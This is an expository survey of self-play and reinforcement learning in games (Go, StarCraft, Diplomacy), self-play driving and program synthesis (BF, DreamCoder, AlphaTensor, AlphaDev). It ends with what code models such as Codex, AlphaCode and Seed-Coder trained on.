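AlphaStar used human data in three ways to get past this. It started from the imitation network, received a penalty whenever its choices differed from that network's, and in some games received a reward for following a build order taken from a human game. The experiments without human data stopped after 10<sup>10</sup> steps, so they do not prove that a longer run would have failed. DeepMind still judged that a system without prior knowledge had "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

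### Diplomacy: strong play that nobody else can join

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Attacks usually need support, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. Most research has used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and must read one another's intentions from their moves.

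A Diplomacy player may control 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, which gives about 10<sup>24</sup> combinations in a single turn. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, therefore trained DipNet, the first successful neural network for the game, on more than 150,000 human games before improving it by self-play. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which combined human data with a search one turn ahead and ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

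*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) then introduced DORA, a program that learned without human games. It trained much as AlphaGo Zero had, but with a different kind of search. On each turn, a policy network proposed about 50 sets of orders for each player. The program then used a value network's estimates of the outcomes to look for an equilibrium among these orders, a mixture of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. Training moved both networks towards the output of this calculation.

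The difficulty was finding good orders that the network never proposed. In one position, France was winning unless Austria chose one of two sets of orders, and a random choice had about one chance in a million of being either. DORA looked for such orders by taking a good set, picking a place on the map, and randomly changing the orders of the units around it. In tests on a two-player version of the game, this raised the program's rating by 96 Elo points, while trying entirely random orders raised it by 29. For computer programs, as for these orders, a small change to a good solution is far more likely to be good than a random solution.

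Self-play worked in the two-player version of Diplomacy, as it had in Go. After about a week of training on 192 graphics processors, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% over 26 games, corrected for luck.

In the full seven-player game, a program's results depended on the other players. A player's score is its share of the squared centre counts, so seven equal players would average 14.3% each. Bakhtin and colleagues played one copy of a program against six copies of another.

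| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the separate run | DORA | 3.2% |
| A version that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same version | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot, one of the strongest programs trained on human games, played very badly among DORA agents, while DORA was slightly below average among SearchBot agents. Two DORA runs also played badly among each other's agents, although they used the same method and differed only in their random starting settings. Simple weakness cannot explain that result.

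The rules of the game suggest why, since a support order must name the exact move it supports. Suppose two allied armies could each lead an attack while the other helps. Either arrangement works, but only if both players choose the same one. A group that always settles on one arrangement plays well together, but a newcomer used to the opposite one spoils the attack and gets no help with its own. Many equilibria of this kind exist, and self-play can settle on any of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that even infinite computing power would not solve this, because nothing in self-play favours the conventions that people use. They give the example of agents inventing a language among themselves, which would almost certainly not be English.

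Human data did help, but how the researchers used it mattered a great deal. They compared agents of the same network design in games against a mixed population of programs:

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and human-trained proposals throughout self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from human play throughout | 28% |
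| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 29% |

Starting from human games gained only two points, because reward then pulled the agent away from human habits. As training went on, DORA and DNVI both became worse at predicting what people would do. Diplodocus prevented this by changing what each simulated player tried to maximise:

adjusted score = expected score − λ × D(π‖τ)

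Here π is the player's set of move probabilities, τ is the set from a network trained to imitate people, and D measures how far apart they are (zero if they are identical). λ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. After many rounds of the calculation, the probability of a move becomes proportional to τ × e<sup>Q/λ</sup>, where Q is the move's expected score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B has an expected score of 0.60 against 0.50 for A. At λ = 1 the program plays B 11% of the time, almost as people do. At λ = 0.1 it plays B 23% of the time, and at λ = 0.01 more than 99.9%. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of λ values, some following habit and some calculating closely, while it mostly used a very small λ for its own moves. It therefore expected roughly human behaviour from everyone else and played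 to win against that.

The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people who did not know which player was the machine. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo rating, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. But three expert players, who judged the games without knowing which participant was which, all named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest player and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

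Brown, who worked on both DORA and Diplodocus, compared the problem to sitting at a table where everyone speaks French, so it makes sense to speak French too. Meta's later program Cicero also had to negotiate in written English, and Quanta Magazine reports that in 2022 it reached "human-level play" over 40 games.

### Driving without human drivers

Driving lies between Go and Diplomacy, because a collision is an unambiguous failure but drivers also depend on one another's habits. In 2025, researchers at Apple used a simulator called Gigaflow to train a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic. Copies of the policy controlled all the road users, and the training used no recordings of human driving. The policy covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which it hit something or left the road.

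That figure comes from traffic made up of copies of the policy, so it resembles DORA's success among other DORAs. Gigaflow's policy also did better than earlier systems in scenes recorded from real traffic, which is stronger evidence that it could cope with people. But *SPACeR* (2025) explains that such policies still drift away from human behaviour and become hard for people to predict, which is one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. Its remedy resembles Diplodocus in using a model trained on human driving to reward the policy for driving as people do. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises such remedies because a penalty based on recorded drivers keeps the learner close to those recordings, and a separate reference model requires more computation. It also notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps, with road users that all moved in the same way.

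Both approaches were still in use in 2026. *SHRED* (2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations, giving each type its own way of moving, rewards and goals. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a group preparing to drive in the Estonian city of Tartu tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with different software. Their models performed worse than Gigaflow and in places drove unlike people. The group had changed the training process, so they did not test the original method exactly, but their work suggests that Gigaflow's results are hard to repeat.

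### The strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play can leave exploitable weaknesses even where it works best. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program in the AlphaZero tradition. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well in general. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around the attacker's group, does not defend the ring in time as the attacker surrounds it, and loses the whole ring. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

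Copies of a program tend to share its blind spots. If neither copy detects the danger to a ring of stones in Go, neither exploits it, and their games offer little to learn from. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to expose such weaknesses. Its designers still cautioned that their test, in which opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, could not show how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly. DORA had the same problem in two-player Diplomacy. It beat top humans, but an opponent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of the time.

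Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three repairs. They trained the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, ran repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changed the type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Go programs have continued to train since then, so the win rates may have changed. The result still shows that adding counterexamples to self-play can remove particular mistakes without teaching the general lesson behind them.

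### The conditions for success, and how programming compares

Taken together, these cases suggest four conditions under which self-play has worked with little or no human data:

1. The rules are exact and cheap to apply. Self-play needs billions of steps of experience to reach human level or beyond, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), so each step has to cost very little.
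2. Every attempt ends in a clear outcome, or in one that people can make clear with extra rewards, as in Dota 2.
3. The learner has an opponent of about its own strength, and ideally a varied set of them.
4. Success does not depend on matching human conventions.

Programming meets the first condition well. A Python interpreter applies the rules of the language exactly, and a short program runs in milliseconds. In Go, a program can evaluate the position after every move, but half a Python function usually won't run, so a look-ahead search has to finish the code before testing it. Large projects are also slower to check, because their tests can take minutes.

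The outcome is less clear in programming, since each task needs its own definition of success. A system could set its own tasks, with a proposer and a solver taking the place of two Go players. But in the 2025 interview, Brown warned that outside two-player zero-sum games "you're going to end up with really weird behavior" from the same kind of self-play. If one model earns points for setting mathematics problems that another cannot solve, it can ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for a language model to compute and teaches it almost nothing useful. Programming allows even worse tasks, such as finding an input that a cryptographic function turns into a given string of digits. The computer could check any answer instantly, but the solver would have practically no chance of finding one.

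This also affects the third condition. A Go player can make the game hard for an opponent only by playing well, but a proposer can make a problem hard in many ways that have nothing to do with good programming. Somebody therefore has to decide which problems are worthwhile.

One way around the difficulty is to train a language model by self-play on real zero-sum games and test whether the skill carries over to other reasoning. *SPIRAL* reports that it did. Its models were already pretrained, however, so the games may have strengthened reasoning learned from human text. An AI trained only on poker would not know what a Python function is.

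Programming most plainly fails the fourth condition. People write requests in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. Programs call libraries whose function names somebody chose years ago, and other people have to read and change the code. Like two separately trained copies of DORA, two self-taught systems might be incompatible even if both write correct programs. For example, one might report a missing file by returning −1, while the other stops with an error. Either convention works, but a program that expects one will mishandle the other.

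*Self-Play By Analogy*, an essay on language models, makes a related prediction. Chess players left alone for long enough should converge on good chess, because they can tell when they have lost, but an isolated community that shares a language tends to develop a dialect. This comparison only partly fits code. An interpreter rejects code that breaks its grammar and gives each instruction a fixed meaning, so a self-taught programmer cannot drift far in either. Nothing comparable fixes the conventions for names, error handling, project layout or interpreting vague requests. As with traffic rules, developers can turn some conventions into automatic checks and include them in the reward, but they cannot easily do this for what a customer meant by "make the page simpler".

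A textbook-only learner has an advantage over DORA here because its books are human data. They teach common names, customary ways to report errors, and what people usually ask programs to do. The Diplomacy results suggest that this would help most if the learner kept referring to the books while it practised. DNVI started from human games, but nothing kept it close to them in later training, and it did hardly better than DORA.

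AlphaStar depended heavily on human games, even though StarCraft has exact rules, a clear winner, evenly matched opponents and no need for human partners. Early trial and error almost never produced a complete strategy worth rewarding. A system that learned programming from the rules alone would face the same obstacle unless people made the first problems very small or provided examples.

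## Programs learned from reward alone, 2018 to 2026

A programming language with eight instructions allows 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, programs that are 20 instructions long. If a task needs a program of that length, a computer testing a million every second would take about 36,500 years to try them all. Nearly all would earn no reward, so a learner starting from random settings would have almost nothing to learn from.

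Real machine code has far more than eight choices per line, so the number of possible programs grows even faster. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) describes a search system called Makespeare. Its smallest test problem, finding the last zero in a list, has a five-line solution. Trying programs in random order would take about 400 million attempts to find one that works, over 1,000 times as many as Makespeare needed.

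In general, the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives it as proportional to ε<sup>L</sup>, where L is the number of tokens and ε can be read as the chance of choosing each token correctly. If only one program will do, the odds are these:

| Chance of choosing each token correctly | 20-token program | 200-token program |
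|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 (a random choice among eight) | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>181</sup> |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> |
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |

Pretraining moves a model to a lower row of the table before it receives any reward. According to the survey, this is why companies mostly reserve reinforcement learning on code for models that can already program reasonably well. A learner given only the rules starts in the top row and needs another way around the problem.

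### Partial credit in an eight-command language

In 2018 researchers at Google trained networks from random settings to write programs in BF, a language with eight one-character commands. A BF program works on a row of memory cells. Two commands move a pointer along the row, two add or subtract one at the pointer's current cell, one reads a number from the input into that cell, and one writes the cell's number to the output. The last two are a pair of brackets, which repeat whatever is between them until the current cell holds zero. For example, `,[>,]+[,<.]` reverses a list. Its first loop reads the numbers into consecutive cells, and its second moves back through the cells, printing each number. BF is clumsy, but in principle it can compute anything that Python can.

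Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, fixed every BF program at 100 characters, giving about 10<sup>90</sup> possibilities. Yet random search found a list-reversing program in two of 25 runs, each of at most 20 million programs. Most characters in a random BF program have no net effect (a `+` followed by a `-`, for instance), so every short solution has an enormous number of padded versions. The number of possible programs therefore exaggerates the difficulty of very small tasks.

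The researchers also gave partial credit, because they expected a reward of 1 for correct output and 0 for anything else to be too sparse to learn from. Their score measures how much closer a program's output is to the correct list than an empty output would be. A program loses 256 points for each missing or extra number, and for each wrong number it loses the size of the error. If the correct output is 3, 2, 1, an empty output scores 0, the output 3, 2 scores 512, the output 3, 2, 4 scores 765, and the correct list scores 768.

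Even with partial credit, the plain reward rule did only slightly better than random search, solving a task in an average of 3.3 of 25 runs against 2.5. Priority queue training averaged 13.0. This method keeps a list of the ten best programs found so far and trains the network to make them more probable. The network then writes new programs, some of which replace entries on the list. The network starts untrained and the list starts empty. Under the plain rule, a lucky success updates the network only once, while the list keeps it as a training example until better programs replace it.

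Many of the resulting programs were still wrong. On a larger set of up to 1,000 test cases per task, the average number of successful runs fell from 13.0 to 5.7. On a task called echo-alternating, all 25 runs produced a program that passed its training tests, but none of these programs passed the larger set. One program for another task worked only on lists of up to six numbers, because the training tests contained no lists longer than that. No method solved either the task of dividing by two or the task of removing duplicates.

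The researchers supplied the 26 tasks, the test cases (usually 16 per task) and the scoring formula. They also changed the BF interpreter to ignore unmatched brackets, the language's only kind of syntax error. They trained a new network for each task, so nothing one network learned about reversing lists could help another add numbers.

### DreamCoder: bigger building blocks

DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built at MIT and elsewhere, reuses the useful functions it has written, as a human programmer does. Each task is a set of examples, such as "Alan Turing" → "A.T.", and DreamCoder has to find a program that produces every output from its input. It is not strictly reinforcement learning, but it faces the same sparse signal, since a program either fits the examples or does not.

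DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. **Waking.** The system searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying first the ones that a neural network rates as most probable for the examples given.
2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites the solutions in many equivalent forms, looks for pieces that several of them share, and adds the most useful pieces to a library as new functions. A piece qualifies if it makes the library and the solutions, taken together, shorter.
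3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network on the solutions it has found, and also on invented tasks. To invent a task, it assembles a random program from the library and runs it on some inputs.

In one case the system had written two long programs, one to double every number in a list and one to subtract one from every number. Rewriting them exposed a common part, known to programmers as `map`, which applies any given function to each item of a list. There were about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite the two programs, and Ellis and colleagues devised a compact data structure that let the system search these possibilities in minutes.

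The difficulty of the search is roughly breadth<sup>depth</sup>, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the number of steps. A bigger library adds choices but removes steps. In an invented example, a program that needs 32 steps with 20 choices at each has about 4 × 10<sup>41</sup> possibilities. If a library doubles the choices to 40 but cuts the program to five steps, there are only about 100 million. DreamCoder, for example, first learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list with five function calls. The same program written in the starting functions takes 32 calls, and the researchers estimated that brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

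DreamCoder usually had only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a network, but it could generate an unlimited number more. Each invented task has a fairly short solution because a fairly short program produced it. The tasks also become more interesting as the library grows. In a drawing exercise, the early ones were mostly single line segments, while later ones combined shapes in ways that didn't appear in the real tasks. Inventing tasks and learning to solve them was an early form of the proposer and solver roles that later work gave to language models.

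On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterward, with ten minutes per problem. The competition's best entry, CVC4, had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors for each problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same time and processors.

In the hardest test of learning from almost nothing, DreamCoder started with a minimal set of operations from the 1959 language Lisp and the ability to define functions that call themselves. In about five days on 64 processors, it solved all 20 of its exercises, which were of the kind found in introductory courses, and reinvented `map` and several other standard functions. A textbook explains `map` in a page, which gives a fair idea of how much computation a textbook-only learner could save by reading. People chose the 20 exercises, which were similar enough for their solutions to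 share parts.

### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

In 2022 DeepMind applied the methods that had mastered Go to designing algorithms for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven but needs more additions. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a large matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller ones. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

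Methods like Strassen's are lists of steps. Each step adds up some entries of the first matrix, adds up some entries of the second, multiplies the two sums, and adds the product to certain entries of the answer. For example, one of Strassen's steps adds (a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>22</sub>) × (b<sub>11</sub> + b<sub>22</sub>) to c<sub>11</sub> and c<sub>22</sub>.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such lists into a game for one player:

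- **State.** A three-dimensional table (a tensor) records which products of entries the answer still needs. At the start it describes the whole multiplication.
- **Moves.** The player chooses one step, and the program subtracts that step's contribution from the table.
- **Reward.** Every move costs one point, so the best game is the shortest that reduces the table to zeros. If the player runs out of moves first, it also loses points according to an upper limit on how many more steps the remainder would need.

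If the table reaches zero, the steps must add up to exactly the right answer for all matrices. AlphaTensor therefore needed no test cases and could not produce a program that passed its tests but failed elsewhere. The penalty for an unfinished game also gave partial credit, much as the BF score did.

The player, AlphaTensor, adapted AlphaZero's tree search and neural network. Most versions of this game offer more than 10<sup>12</sup> moves at each turn, far more than Go, so the search examined only moves sampled from the network. The researchers also made 5 million practice problems by choosing steps at random and adding them up to make a table, which is easy, whereas finding a short list of steps for a given table is very hard. Training on these problems together with AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone. DreamCoder invented tasks the same way, by starting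 from an answer and deriving the problem.

After about a week of training, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one with 76 multiplications, down from 80. When rewarded for speed on a particular chip, it found methods that ran faster on that chip than Strassen's.

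People defined the problem and chose the numbers that a step could use as multipliers, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues note that limiting the numbers may have ruled out better methods. Simpler searches soon beat some of the results. In one approach, a program starts with a correct list of steps and keeps rewriting pairs of steps into different pairs with the same combined effect. Now and then a step cancels out, which saves a multiplication. Every list along the way is correct, so the program doesn't have to find a first success. By 2026 the modulo-2 records for 5 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 matrices came from this approach. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) describe a program with no neural network that ran more than a billion rewriting steps a second on one graphics processor and cut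 the 7 × 7 record by three, to 245.

### AlphaDev: assembly code as a game

AlphaDev came closer to ordinary programming. It wrote assembly code, the instructions a processor carries out directly, for routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Programmers had already refined these routines for decades because larger sorting programs call them constantly. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, again framed the task as a single-player game and adapted AlphaZero to play it.

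AlphaDev's state consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots) after that program has run on a fixed set of inputs. Unlike most half-written Python functions, an unfinished assembly program will run, so AlphaDev's network has information about what its code does so far. Each move adds one instruction to the end of the program. Most instructions copy a number, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison came out a certain way. Others jump to another part of the program.

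The reward combines correctness and speed. A checker runs each program on test inputs, which for three numbers cover every possible order, and compares the results with sorted lists. For speed, the researchers either penalised longer programs or measured running time. Measuring is slow and noisy, so they trained the network to predict running time and timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs generated.

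| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, best human version | Running time compared with human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 17 | 18 | – |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 numbers | 42 | 46 | – |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 | 4% less |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 | 5% less |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 | 6% less |
| Decode a stored whole number (VarInt) | 27 | 31 | 67% less |

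The researchers optimised the number of instructions and the running time separately. For routines that handle lists of varying length, halving the number of instructions did not come close to halving the running time.

One of AlphaDev's savings was to drop an unnecessary instruction from the usual way of sorting three numbers A, B and C. The last stage computes the smallest of all three, but an earlier comparison has already guaranteed that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough.

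Engineers translated the sorting routines into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's libc++, a standard library that millions of programmers use, accepted them. It was the first change to the library's sorting routines in more than ten years. The new code was up to 70% faster than the old code on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000, partly because it avoided jumps altogether, as the best human versions already did. DeepMind also used AlphaDev on hashing, which turns data into a short code for looking it up. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, report a 30% gain for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google's open-source Abseil library adopted the new function. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, used AlphaDev's sorting routines inside the textbook quicksort algorithm and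 made it about 1.5 times as fast on lists that were already in order.

To find out what learning contributed, Mankowitz and colleagues ran a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. This search failed to find the best sorting routines when it started from an empty program, even though it tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. But when the random search started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on the three fixed-length sorts and used less computing power.

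The claims about the shortest programs have held up less well. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that they had checked about 10<sup>32</sup> programs and proved that none shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Neri (2023) then published programs of 14 and 15 instructions in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The first uses a loop, and the second looks up the final positions in a small table. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's. The proof probably covered only programs that the game allowed. AlphaDev's designers had limited the game to part of the processor's instruction set and ruled out, for example, reading the same memory location twice, which Neri's 14-instruction program does. Such rules make the search manageable, but they also keep the learner from finding any program that breaks them.

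In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025), Ullrich and Hack went back to systematic search, with better rules for discarding hopeless programs early. Their method was about 100 times faster on an ordinary laptop than AlphaDev was on specialised chips. They also proved a new lower limit on the length of a program that sorts four numbers, a proof that AlphaDev's designers had considered out of reach for brute force. Reinforcement learning was therefore one good method among several for code this short.

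### Program search in 2026

Small-scale research on program writers without language models has continued. AlexNot, which Case and Danger (2026) describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It attempts the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, each of which shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot evolves short programs that reproduce the examples, with hand-written pattern detectors to suggest where to start. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger consider this comparable to the three best contest entries of 2025, although those entries were scored on a private set of puzzles. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, AlexNot reached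 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) keeps the reinforcement-learning set-up and has a network write strategies for a simple grid world as programs. Each move fills in one gap in a partly written program according to the grammar of a small, purpose-built language, so the network never writes programs that break the grammar. Its strategies performed about as well as those of a leading search method, and it needed far fewer attempts to find them.

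### From exact tasks to ordinary requests

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev surpassed the best human results of their day without copying human solutions. However, their programs were tiny, and each task had a complete definition of success. AlphaDev's longest sorting routine in the table has 63 instructions, while the projects in SWE-bench have hundreds of thousands of lines. A few test inputs can cover every order of three numbers, but no comparable set of tests exists for a web framework.

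None of these systems takes a request in ordinary language. AlphaDev received test inputs and their sorted versions, AlphaTensor a table of numbers, and DreamCoder sets of examples. In each case a person had already decided what the program should do and expressed it in a form a machine could check. Nothing in the training connected the English word "sort" with putting numbers in order, and more of the same practice would not have done so, but a textbook-only learner could make the connection by reading.

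Reading would also have to make the learner good enough that practice produces some successes to learn from. To expect one success in 1,000 attempts, it must choose each token correctly about 71% of the time for a 20-token program, and about 97% of the time for a 200-token one. These figures again assume that only one program is correct, so the true requirement is lower, but it still rises steeply with length. A library like DreamCoder's might lower it, because a learner that has already written and tested a function can call it with a few tokens.

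## What code models learned from, 2021 to 2026: public repositories and textbook-style text

Unlike DreamCoder, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, a language model can start from a request in English, because it has learned from files that contain both English and code. From 2021, developers collected millions of these files from public repositories. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported that far less text was enough if it resembled a textbook. Their experiment and later ones like it are useful evidence of how much a learner could get from reading only textbooks.

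### Codex and AlphaCode

OpenAI's Codex (2021) learned Python from 54 million public repositories. Chen and colleagues collected 179 GB of files, dropped those that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, and kept 159 GB. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, as much text as 500,000 textbooks.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, while GPT-3 solved none. Codex's score depended heavily on how much code the training text contained. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly published models trained on a collection with about 8% GitHub code, solved 6.4% and 11.4% of the problems. A version of Codex one-twentieth the size of GPT-J did about as well as GPT-J. The comparison is rough because these models came from different groups and differed in other ways.

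Codex started from GPT-3's weights because Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3's English to help with problems described in English. It trained faster that way but performed no better than a model that started from random weights. They suggest this may be because the code collection was so large. Python files contain a lot of English in their comments, documentation and function names, which was apparently enough to learn to follow descriptions of a few sentences. A model trained only on textbooks might therefore manage without general web text, although the model that started from random weights had 159 GB of code to learn from.

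Chen and colleagues then trained the finished model further on correct, standalone functions, which raised the share of problems it solved on the first attempt to 37.7%. Most repository code is quite different, because a typical file depends on other files and does only part of a job. Training on code that resembles the test problems has a large effect on the score, and the effect was even larger in Microsoft's experiment.

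DeepMind's AlphaCode attempted programming contest problems, which take several paragraphs to state and require the solver to work out an algorithm. In one problem, the program receives two strings and must decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing backspace in place of some letters. Typing "ababa" with backspace in place of the first and fourth letters gives "ba". AlphaCode's solution worked backwards from the ends of both strings.

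Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, pretrained their models on 715 GB of GitHub code in 12 languages. The pretrained models could solve very few contest problems. The researchers then trained them on 13,328 past problems with an average of 922 human submissions each, or about 12 million programs. Only about a third of the submissions were correct, but each was labeled correct or incorrect, so the models could learn from the failures too. At contest time, the researchers always prompted the models for a correct solution.

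For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs and discarded those that failed the few example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. A second model generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the surviving programs by their outputs. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total, because correct programs should produce the same outputs while wrong ones fail in many different ways. In ten contests held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, it ranked on average in the top 54.3%, close to the middle. Coding agents have since become much better at programming.

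AlphaCode also needed people's programs to build the tests that checked its answers. Li and colleagues read one accepted program for each of 50 problems and found that 62% of those that passed the original contest tests were wrong, compared with 30% for HumanEval. They made more tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output for it. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%. A learner without correct human solutions would need another way to make its tests this reliable.

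### What recent code models train on

Developers of the strongest models publish little about their training data, but some open models come with detailed accounts. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a model with 8.2 billion parameters that trained on 6 trillion tokens. The main sources, after filtering, were these:

| Source | Tokens | How the developers selected it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub files in 89 languages | About 1 trillion | Removed duplicates and files with syntax errors (98% of the raw data), then the lowest-scoring 10% of the rest |
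| Web pages about code | About 1.2 trillion | Picked out about 3% of a large public web archive as possibly related to code, then filtered by quality |
| Commits (recorded changes to a project) | About 100 billion | Took 74 million changes from 140,000 well-maintained projects |

These add up to much less than 6 trillion tokens, so the model must have trained on much of the text several times.

A language model did most of the quality filtering. The developers had one model grade 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, then trained a smaller model to imitate the grades and ran it on everything else. They argue that hand-written rules miss errors of logic. In their example, a neatly commented function prints a message for each range of temperatures but checks whether the temperature is both below 0 and above 1. A rule that counts comments would accept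 this function.

The model graders were biased toward tidy layouts. They gave high marks to documentation and online shops and low marks to forums, where the content was often valuable but the format messy. The developers corrected for this by setting separate thresholds for each type of page. On forums, people describe confusing errors and others suggest the cause. Textbooks contain little of that, and even less of what a model can learn from commits. For each commit, the model received a short message and part of the project before the change, and had to predict which files changed and how. The task in SWE-bench is nearly the same.

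Mellum 2, released in 2026 by the software company JetBrains, trained on more text and used much more that models had written. As Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe it, the mixture changed over three phases:

| Phase | Tokens | Web and general text | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 trillion | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.79 trillion | 44% | 42% | 14% |
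| 3 | 1.69 trillion | 23% | 59% | 18% |

The percentages work out to about 3.6 trillion tokens of code. Raw source files contributed only 958 billion of them, even though the model trained on those files three times. The other three-quarters consisted of web pages containing code and of synthetic or derived material, such as program summaries, translations between programming languages, generated tests, code reviews and explanations for learners. By 2026, then, a good part of an open code model's training data had the form of teaching material.

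### Experiments that change only the data

These models differ in size, design and training, so comparing their scores cannot show which data mattered. Controlled experiments keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this with a version of AlphaCode that had about a billion parameters. They pretrained it on different collections, trained every version on the contest problems, and measured the share of new problems it solved with ten submissions each:

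| Pretraining data | Choosing from 1,000 programs | Choosing from 100,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| GitHub, Python only | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| General text with some GitHub code | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| GitHub, 12 languages | 12.4% | 21.5% |

Any pretraining was better than none. The Python row is not quite comparable because that version also trained on and wrote only Python in the later stages. When the system could choose from 100,000 programs, pretraining on general text scored only 0.3 points below pretraining on GitHub, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the GitHub figure (20.5% to 22.2%). With only 1,000 programs, pretraining on code had a clear advantage. A model that more often writes a correct program needs fewer attempts, so practice would take much less computation.

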